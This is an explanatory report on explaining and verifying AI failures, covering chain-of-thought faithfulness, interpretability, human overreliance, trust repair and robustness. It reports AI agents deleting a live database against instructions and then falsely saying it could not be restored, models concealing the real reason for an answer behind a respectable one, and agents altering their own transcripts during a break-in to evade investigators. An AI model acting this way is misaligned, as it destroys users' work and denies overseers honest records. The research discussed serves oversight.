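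*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests can underrate how faithful a model's written reasoning is, because a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. In one of its examples, the reasoning reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be clear, which leads to the hinted answer. The written steps may then be a true account of how the model got there, so it is fair to object to treating every unmentioned hint as a lie. But someone investigating the wrong answer would want to know why the model stretched the meaning of "path", and the reasoning doesn't explain that.

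Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the opposite case, in which the cause appears in the reasoning. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a one-sentence instruction in the models' reasoning to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Without the instruction, over 99% of the lists included the obvious choice. With it, between 7% and 44% did, depending on the model and the reason given for the omission. The written reasoning therefore affects the answer.

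Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left Einstein out. The models disclosed the planted reason between 1% and 18% of the time when it was extreme (hatred of humans), and between 14% and 71% of the time when it was mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Otherwise they usually gave an unrelated, respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers used a strict definition of disclosure and apparently asked the question even when the list still included the expected name.

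The reasoning a model wrote at the time is therefore better evidence about a failure than anything it writes when asked later. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database although he had told it not to change anything. It then wrote that it could not restore the data. He could check that claim by trying Replit's rollback function himself, which worked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which sounds like a reason because people do panic, but he had no way to check it.

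Records made at the time have weaknesses too. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. The evaluator METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, and that about 7% of those it assessed contained successful alterations, all small. It could not rule out having missed better ones.

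Even so, imperfect reasoning can be good enough to raise an alarm, because a monitor can detect a problem without getting its cause right, which an explanation must do. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's internal activity may be another source of evidence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on internal activity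 recorded before the model had written any reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a hint, and did so as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

### Reading the network's internals

A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to produce its output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how some of them produce others. In the arithmetic study, Anthropic identified patterns of activity that stand for concepts, called "features", and traced how they affect each other.

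Researchers can use the same method to tell some real calculations from invented ones. When they asked the model for the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal activity, which included a feature for the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led to that answer.

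Researchers can check such a finding by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the output changes as they expect. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", apparently using features for Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than seeing that the Texas features were active, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

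But the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it showed may have come from the tools rather than the model. Understanding the result took a few hours of work for a prompt of a few dozen words, while an agent that has just deleted a database may have produced thousands of words of reasoning.

A newer method translates activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Leaving something important out of the description should make the activations harder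 to rebuild, so training favors descriptions that include it.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to examine the model and found cases where its activations indicated that it was being tested, although its text did not mention a test. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, so the two copies could in principle come to use ordinary words in a private sense that misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

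Such checks are needed because standard methods can produce convincing but false results. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran so many comparisons that some were bound to show a response by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that the field's main methods, including some that intervene in the network, can produce equally convincing explanations of networks with random settings. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

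Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models, which had proved difficult, and towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team was having more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already used monitors based on this method in its products, but the team did not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey also said there was a growing need to find the root causes of misbehavior, because AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

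Although others in the field have become more cautious, the company Goodfire claims that the individual units of language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. It found that most units had only one recognizable role, and that automatically written descriptions could predict when they would be active. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, praises this work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' models, whose designs are secret. It is also uncertain whether descriptions that are accurate for ordinary text remain accurate in the unusual situations where failures tend to occur.

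Interpretability can sometimes establish why a model gave a particular answer, but investigators can't yet rely on it to do so after a failure. In the Hugging Face case, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals. METR couldn't question the model afterwards either, because OpenAI said it was no longer available even to OpenAI's own researchers. Investigators needed a copy of the system that failed, whatever method they might have used.

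### What would confirm an explanation of a failure

An explanation of a failure is worth believing if it predicts failures nobody had seen, and if changing the cause it names stops them. These tests work for every kind of explanation above, including a model's explanation of itself, because the source of a hypothesis doesn't matter if it passes.

Anthropic's research on invented answers comes close to meeting this standard. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people it has no information about, but features that respond to familiar names can switch that default off. Anthropic attributes some invented answers to names that are familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model has no other information about the person. To test the mechanism, the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, and activated the features for known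 answers. The model then consistently answered that he plays chess.

That experiment shows that the cause Anthropic named can produce the failure, but not that it produced the invented answer a particular customer received last week. To establish that, researchers would have to rerun the customer's question with the features suppressed and see whether the model declined to answer.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes near a footbridge. One engineer thinks the cause is the bridge's shadow under a low sun, and another thinks it is the bridge itself. Both explanations fit the incident. But if the shadow is the cause, the car should also brake for a tree's shadow in the late afternoon, and if the bridge is the cause, it should brake there even on a cloudy day. The engineers could settle which is right with a few hours of test driving, but not by discussing which sounds more likely.

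Changing the cause needs care, because a change can remove a failure for the wrong reason. If the engineers make the software less sensitive to everything on the road, the car will stop braking for shadows, but it may also stop braking for parked cars. They should check that the car still brakes when it should, and that changes of a similar size elsewhere in the software don't also remove the failure.

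A correct explanation also makes it much easier to find out whether a rare failure is gone. Suppose the car brakes for no reason on one trip in 10,000. On ordinary roads, it would take about 30,000 trips without a false braking to be 95% sure that the failure had become rarer. But if the explanation is good enough for engineers to stage scenes in which the car wrongly brakes nine times out of ten, five staged scenes without braking would be enough. If the fault were still present, the chance of the car not braking in any of the five would be $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. The scenes would have to differ in details such as the road, the time of day and the shape of the shadow, because showing the same software an identical scene five times amounts to one test.

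## How people respond to explanations before and after a failure

A true explanation can still do harm if people respond to it badly. An explanation of a program's diagnosis should make a doctor more willing to follow the program when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong. If it only makes her more willing to follow the program, she will accept more of its mistakes. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance.

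### Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured both errors. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each judged 16 reviews, first alone and then again after seeing a program's classification, and earned 12 cents for each correct answer. Half also saw highlights, made with LIME, on the words that had most influenced the program.

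The program judged 86% of reviews correctly in general, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the 16 reviews so that it judged only half of them correctly. They did not tell people how accurate it was.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the program's answer when it was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to the program's answer when it was wrong | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Accuracy before seeing the program's answer | 55.5% | 53.9% |
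| Accuracy afterwards | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without highlights, people who disagreed with the program switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They kept 72% of their correct answers when the program contradicted them, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognize bad advice. But they also kept 70% of their incorrect answers, so they were probably just reluctant to change their answers. Buijsman cites the 72% as evidence that people ignored a much more accurate system, but that isn't quite right either, because the program did no better than chance on these 16 reviews.

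The highlights seem to have helped a little. People accepted more of the correct advice, though the increase was only just statistically significant, and they did not accept significantly more of the wrong advice. But they were not significantly more accurate with the program's help than without it.

Other studies of this kind of explanation have had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five that showed people which features had influenced a particular output. This improved people's reliance in two of the studies, worsened it in two and made no difference in one. Buijsman cites four studies in which feature scores or counterfactuals did little to improve people's decisions. Wang and Yin's study is on both lists because it tested four kinds of explanation and only one helped.

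Buijsman points out that people who saw such explanations were usually no better at predicting what the system would do with a new input. He infers that the tools did not make the systems understandable, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would achieve. That is a fair reading, but it also means the experiments provide no evidence that real understanding would help.

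Telling people how accurate a system is may work better than explaining its answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes an older experiment on fake hotel reviews and separates two kinds of loss. People can follow a program too often or too rarely overall, or they can follow it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. People who knew the program's accuracy did about as well as those who saw highlighted words at following it the right amount, and better at choosing when to follow it.

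A model's stated accuracy has little effect on how often people agree with it. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

### Why a better system can lead to worse decisions

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job. He took the applicants from an international survey that had tested their math skills and asked the recruiters to judge only those skills, so he could check their answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI system whose quality they knew. Recruiters judged applicants less accurately with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept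 the recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who could improve on a mediocre system's advice but stopped trying when the system was good.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a mathematical model, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose a recruiter can accept a recommendation that is right with probability $p$, or make an effort that costs her $C$ and always gives the right answer. The effort is worthwhile only if

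$$1 - C > p$$

If $C$ is 0.2, the recruiter will check a system that is 75% accurate and get every answer right, but she will accept the recommendations of a system that is 85% accurate without checking and be wrong 15% of the time. This example exaggerates the effect, because real recruiters make mistakes even when they try hard.

Dell'Acqua's result matters for the claim that a good track record can replace explanations, because a good track record also gives people a reason to stop checking. He did not test explanations.

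In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) tested how people respond when a system becomes less accurate. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave them answers, instructions or both. According to Buijsman, people who got only answers relied on the chatbot more while it was accurate, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy fell. Those who had relied on it most then did worst.

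Buijsman calls the instructions explanations and concludes that explanations seem to reduce this risk. That may be true, but instructions for solving a puzzle don't necessarily explain how the chatbot reached its answer. People may have caught its mistakes because they had learned to solve the puzzles themselves.

General training in how to use a system can even make people perform worse with it. Buijsman also describes an experiment with 758 management consultants, in which those using GPT-4 gave worse answers to a business problem than those working without it. The drop was 16% for consultants without training and 29% for those who had taken a short course on using the model. The course may have made them more confident in a tool that was bad at this task.

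### Explanations that make mistakes easy to see

A Stanford analysis found that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* summarizes the analysis.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies that tested these conditions with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was wrong in one maze out of five. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

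In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, it made them do so less often. Tracing a path through a small maze is about as much work as solving the maze, but in a large maze, tracing is far easier than solving. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, even in the largest mazes, presumably because they were tedious to follow.

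People also checked more when they had more to gain. They accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a small exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed 15 people a version in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit.

These are good results, but a highlighted path is an unusual explanation because a person can use it to check the answer without knowing how the system found the exit. There is no such path for a cancer diagnosis or a credit limit. The blue version also requires software that can detect when its path has crossed a wall, and such software could avoid the mistake. The studies support giving people something they can check, whether or not it explains the system.

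In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, part of one, or none. The partial explanations, which were designed to make people think, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, possibly because they left people some of the work to do.

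Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each piece of advice and instead form a general habit of following a system or not. They tried to interrupt this habit with "cognitive forcing", for example by making people wait before seeing the system's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on both wrong and correct advice, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which ones they trusted could therefore easily choose the wrong ones.

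### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied how people used such explanations when answering questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

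A contradiction in an explanation is useful because readers can notice it without being experts, just as they can notice a path that goes through a wall. But as models get better at writing, their wrong explanations may contain fewer contradictions.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three other aids with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. The first aid was a permanent warning about relying on the model, the second highlighted the words the model was uncertain about, and the third implied the answer without stating it. Each aid reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow the model, presumably because people also rejected more of its correct answers. In some conditions, people became more confident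 after making a bad decision about whether to follow the model.

A third study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes a model's explanation from the evidence behind it. People who used the explanations more often in their decisions said they relied on the system more (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. People who are already wary may be the ones who look for evidence, so this doesn't show that evidence makes people more careful. But like Kim and colleagues' result on sources, it suggests that giving users material to check as well as an explanation would help them catch errors.

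All these experiments are a limited guide to unexpected failures, because their participants met errors often. The advice was wrong in half of the hotel reviews and a fifth of the mazes. A driver whose car brakes without cause once in 10,000 trips has much less reason to stay alert. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that better average performance by people and AI together can hide rare but severe failures. Most studies are also short. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that researchers have mainly tested methods such as cognitive forcing within single sessions, so nobody knows whether people still pay attention after a month.

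### Restoring trust and deserving it

When researchers study failures, they tend to measure changes in trust instead. They ask people how much they trust the system before the failure, just after it, and again after the system apologizes or explains what went wrong. If trust rises again, they call this trust repair. But restored trust is a success only if the system now warrants it. If the fault is still there, people would be safer if their trust had not recovered.

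Suppose a robotaxi has just braked for no reason. In the example used earlier, this raised the probability that the car had a flaw from 10% to 92%. If the car then apologizes, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a flaw:

$$\frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{apology})}{P(\text{no flaw} \mid \text{apology})} = \frac{0.92}{0.08} \times \frac{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{flaw})}{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{no flaw})}$$

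If the company has programmed all its cars to apologize after braking hard, the last fraction is 1, and the passenger should still put the probability of a flaw at 92%. The company may owe her an apology, but the apology isn't evidence about the brakes. The same goes for an explanation that the car would give whether or not anyone had fixed the fault. An explanation should change her estimate only if a car with the flaw would be less likely to give it, or if somebody can use it to work out what to test.

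### Explanations, apologies, promises and denials

Researchers mostly compare four responses to a failure: explaining it, apologizing, promising to do better, and denying responsibility. They don't agree on which works best. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) says that earlier studies have consistently favored explanations, apologies and promises, but *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of all four that found mixed results.

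Tabatabaei and colleagues describe studies in which a detailed explanation restored trust better than a general admission that something had gone wrong, and an explanation worked better with an apology than without one. In another study, a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. But when a robot in a further study made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if the robot had said nothing. This reaction seems sensible, because the second failure showed that the promise was worthless.

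Repeated failures weaken the other responses too. Webb and colleagues report that Esterwood and Robert tested all four over several failures, and that none fully repaired people's trust in the robot's integrity or returned trust to its original level. Webb and colleagues add that people may not have had time to recover before the next failure.

Bai and Chen tested a robot that departed from a person's directions and then gave different explanations. Blaming an outside cause restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of success, because a company that chose explanations by their effect on trust would learn to blame outside causes even when they weren't at fault.

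In the other study, Robinette and colleagues simulated an emergency in which people could choose whether to follow a robot out of a building. The result is usually read as showing that more people followed the robot if it tried to repair their trust during the emergency rather than straight after its earlier failure. On that reading, the emergency is the better time to repair trust, but people benefit from following the robot only if it knows the way out.

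### Recent experiments with robots

Webb and colleagues tested an explanation for a refusal rather than an error. In their study, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help. It told half the players only that it was busy, and told the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building.

Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game. At the refusal, the average fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 in both groups, so the explanation did not reduce the initial drop. By the end, it had recovered to 7.9 among players who heard the explanation and 6.2 among the others. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. Only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant,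 but that doesn't show that the two groups differed.

In the game, the robot was helping someone escape, so the players who trusted it again were right to do so. But they could not see that it was helping, and they would probably have reacted the same way to a lie. The robot also had no fault to fix, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond when a robot explains a malfunction.

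Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that malfunctioned three times, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or failing to grasp one. After a malfunction, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, apologized and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologized and said exactly what had gone wrong. In the last case, it also corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece.

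In one study, people rated a robot higher when it acknowledged a failure, whether vaguely or exactly. This was clearest for misplaced pieces and failed grasps. The exact explanation always came with an apology, and often with a correction, so the study can't show how much the explanation itself contributed. Trust also fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in different ways. This may be reasonable, since people can learn to watch for a familiar fault, though doing so doesn't make the robot more reliable.

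In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered building materials and counted bricks. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. The study did not test explanation. Trust recovered by 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task, mostly in answers to questions about how the robot communicated and less in answers about its competence. People seem to have distinguished to some extent between the robot's manners and its ability to do the task.

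### When trust rises without new evidence

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to measure a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness side by side. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law. Without telling them, an observer sometimes altered the instructions to the chatbot to put a flaw in its answer, correct an earlier flaw or add an explanation. The test system calculated a human trust score $H$, mainly from whether people accepted the answers, and a machine score $M$ from the observer's judgments. It then compared them:

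$$\Delta = H - M$$

If $\Delta$ was above a small threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, the person trusted the chatbot too much.

Explanations that added information without changing whether the answer was correct raised the human score in 7 of 10 cases and the machine score in none. When people already trusted the chatbot too much, which is when the design called for explanations, these explanations narrowed the gap in only 1 of 4 cases, while corrections narrowed it in all 6.

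This is a clear example of trust rising without new evidence that the system is correct, but the human score rose by an average of only 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine score could not have risen, because the test's rules did not count such explanations as evidence. That score also depended on an observer's opinion and on unvalidated starting values. Ding and colleagues say they did not design the study to establish causes or to generalize to other users.

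Their other results suggest that people often don't notice failures. The human score stayed the same after 16 of the 25 times a flaw lowered the machine score. Correcting a flaw lowered the human score in 3 of 9 cases, perhaps because it drew attention to a mistake the person had missed. A person who has just learned that the chatbot makes mistakes may be right to trust it less, though an engineer trying to restore trust would count those three cases as failures.

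None of these experiments tested whether people regain trust more readily when engineers have fixed the fault. Researchers could test this by repairing a system for half of the participants and explaining the earlier failure to half of each group. They could count, as Schemmer and colleagues did, how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong. If the explanation made people equally willing to follow the repaired system and the broken one, it would have restored their trust without helping them judge whether the system deserved it.

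## Robustness: what a failure shows and what explaining it can repair

Whether a system deserves renewed trust depends on how often it will fail again, and in what conditions. A good record helps predict this only if future conditions resemble past ones. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) mentions a program that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease. When researchers studied it in Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

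### Reliability and robustness

Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions, and robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions change. Confidence in a model usually means confidence in its reliability, as Vandenburgh (2023) notes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, but a system can be reliable without being robust.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness requires four choices. Someone has to say what should stay stable (the target), what may change (the modifier), which changes count (the domain), and how far the target may move (the tolerance). The target is robust if

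$$d(T,\,T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D$$

Here $T$ is the target's original value, $T_m$ is its value after someone sets the modifier to $m$, $d$ is the distance between the two, $D$ is the domain and $\alpha$ is the tolerance.

One of their examples is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Suppose a hospital has three scanners and wants the model's accuracy to differ by no more than two percentage points between them. If the model is right 90% of the time on the two new scanners and 80% of the time on the old one, it isn't robust. But if only one X-ray in 100 comes from the old scanner, the overall accuracy is 89.9%, and anyone who looks only at the average will miss that patients on the old scanner get wrong results twice as often as everyone else.

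Robustness concerns the worst case within a chosen range, however rare that case is. No model is robust to every change, so the word means little until someone states the range. A traffic-light detector could be robust to rain and darkness but not to a low yellow moon. If its engineers never thought to include the moon, the failure shows that they chose too narrow a range, even if they ran every test properly. Robustness is also no use on its own, since a model that is right half the time in all conditions is perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote note that a model that does badly in ordinary conditions has more serious problems than a lack of robustness.

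There is also a limit to how much robustness anyone can ask for. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a program that reads handwritten digits. It seems reasonable to trust its label "2" only if the label would survive any change to the picture below some fixed size, but the only programs that meet this requirement call every picture a 2 or none. This is because a long series of such changes can turn a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 3, and if the label has to survive every step, the program must also call the 3 a 2.

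This version of the proof assumes that every picture along the way is realistic, though Hornischer's main theorem replaces that assumption with others. His most promising alternative is a probabilistic notion of robustness, without a sharp cutoff. In practice, any useful classifier has borderline cases in which a tiny change alters the label, so a failure on one of these is less alarming than a failure on a case any person would find easy.

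### What one failure does to the evidence

Suppose a robotaxi has made 1,000 trips without braking for no reason, and then does so on the next trip. To estimate its failure rate, we can start from a "uniform prior", which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first trip. After $n$ trips with $r$ failures, the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, after the 1,000 good trips, and 2/1,003, or about 0.2%, after the failure. The 95% upper bound, which is the highest plausible failure rate, also rises, from 0.3% to 0.47%. With no failures, the bound is about $3/n$, because a system with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through $n$ trips without failing. With one failure, it is about $4.74/n$.

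By this calculation, one failure after a long run of successes lowers the system's estimated reliability, but not drastically. The passenger in an earlier example had more reason for alarm because she began with two definite hypotheses, that the car was sound or that it was flawed, and a single failure was strong evidence that it was flawed. Here nobody begins with such hypotheses. This suits computational reliabilism, the view that an opaque system should be judged by evidence of its reliability, and on these figures that evidence is still fairly good.

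But the calculation assumes that future trips will be like past ones. Suppose engineers find that the car braked because the sun was low, and that the sun was low on 11 of the 1,001 trips. They can now make one estimate for trips with a low sun and another for the rest.

| | Trips | Failures | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 11 | 1 | 2/13, about 15% |
| High sun | 990 | 0 | 1/992, about 0.1% |

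In winter, trips with a low sun might come to make up a fifth of the total. The overall rate would then be

$$0.2 \times 15.4\% + 0.8 \times 0.1\% \approx 3.2\%$$

That is about 16 times the estimate the company would have made without the explanation. The software is the same, but people now use it in different conditions. A true explanation therefore shows both where to worry and where there is little need to. On trips with a high sun, the car is as good as its record suggested before the failure.

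The 15% is a rough estimate, since one failure in eleven trips is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 34%. A more serious problem is that the formula gives 15% for any feature the failed trip shares with ten others. If the passenger was one of 11 who wore a green coat, the estimated failure rate is 15% for trips with green coats and 0.1% for the rest. Every trip has thousands of features, so anyone who looks for a pattern after a failure will find one.

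Engineers need new cases to tell a cause from a coincidence. If the failure rate under a low sun is 15%, the car has about a 4% chance of completing 20 more such trips without a failure. If the sun is irrelevant, the car will very probably complete all 20.

A company that skips this step can take false comfort from its explanation. Suppose it blames the failure on a footbridge the car was passing, sends its cars by another route, and expects a failure rate of 0.1%. When winter comes, the real rate will be about 30 times higher.

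### Testing software again after a failure

Engineers who test safety-critical software faced this problem long before modern AI. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The reactor's owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the program would fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. Starting from a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure.

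If the program fails during the test, engineers have to find and fix the fault and then test the program again. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright point out that this ignores the failure, although it looks cautious because it gives no credit for the successes before it. Even a program that nobody ever repaired would eventually pass if engineers repeated the test often enough. Littlewood and Wright calculated how long the second test should be if the failure counts as evidence.

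| Emergency on which the program first failed | Further emergencies it must handle without failing |
|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests that the program is poor, so the second test has to be longer than the first. After a late failure, the second test can be shorter.

Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, based on how likely the program is to get through a given number of *future* emergencies. Under this rule the second test is always longer than the first. Even a program that failed on the last emergency of the first test would have to handle at least 4,627 more.

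These figures do not allow for any improvement from the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that faults differ in how often they cause failures, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, so removing one may make hardly any difference. A bad repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. They admit that their calculations do not account for that risk, so the second test may still be too short.

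A good explanation could justify lowering the estimated failure rate somewhat after a repair, because it can show how much the fault contributed. In the robotaxi example, low sun accounts for about 0.17 percentage points of the failure rate over the original trips (15.4% of 1.1%). If engineers fix the low-sun fault and the car passes enough new tests in low sun, they can justify subtracting most of that amount. Knowing only that they changed something and the car hasn't failed since would not justify the subtraction.

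But it is harder to be sure that a repair to a neural network changed nothing else. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often check which other parts of the program depend on it. Retraining a network can change millions of numbers at once, so the company's record of successes only partly applies to the retrained network. The reactor's owner also had a simulator that produced a realistic mix of emergencies, and could tell whether the program had handled each one correctly. Nobody has an equivalent for everything people might ask a chatbot.

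Testing becomes hopeless for very rare failures. Using the $3/n$ rule, a company that wanted to be 95% sure that its cars cause fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would have to drive 300 million miles without one. After a single fatal crash, it would need 474 million in total. Even passing a long test gives less assurance than people might expect. Under a uniform prior, a system that has handled $n$ cases without failing will handle the next $k$ without failing with probability

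$$\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

The chance that the reactor program will handle all of the next 1,000 emergencies is therefore only about 82%. If $k$ equals $n$, the chance is about one half, however large $n$ is. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

This is a difficulty for the view that a record can always replace an explanation. If a failure would be catastrophic and must therefore be extremely rare, no feasible record can show that it is rare enough. People then need another reason to believe the system is safe, such as knowledge of how it works or a second safeguard that doesn't depend on it. The reactor had such a safeguard, a simple backup system without software, which is why a target of one failure in 1,000 was acceptable.

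### Adversarial examples

Even a good explanation of a fault may not show how to fix it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have made models classify harmless moles as malignant by adding invisible noise to photographs, and stop signs as speed limit signs by putting small stickers on them.

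Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Pictures contain what they call "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that people can't recognize. Tiny changes to a picture can destroy or reverse these patterns. An ordinary network uses them because its training rewards only correct labels. An attacker can make the network label a dog as a cat by adding the patterns that go with "cat" to the dog's picture.

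Their evidence included two experiments. In one, they altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labeled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the results. To a person, the pictures would have looked mislabeled. The new network still did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so it must have learned something useful from patterns that people can't see. In the other, they removed most of these patterns from a set of pictures and trained a network on them in the usual way. That network resisted attacks better than an ordinary one did.

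This is a strong explanation by the standards discussed earlier, because it made surprising predictions and changing the supposed cause changed the result. But it is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one particular network, which it calls "adversarial bugs", rather than these patterns.

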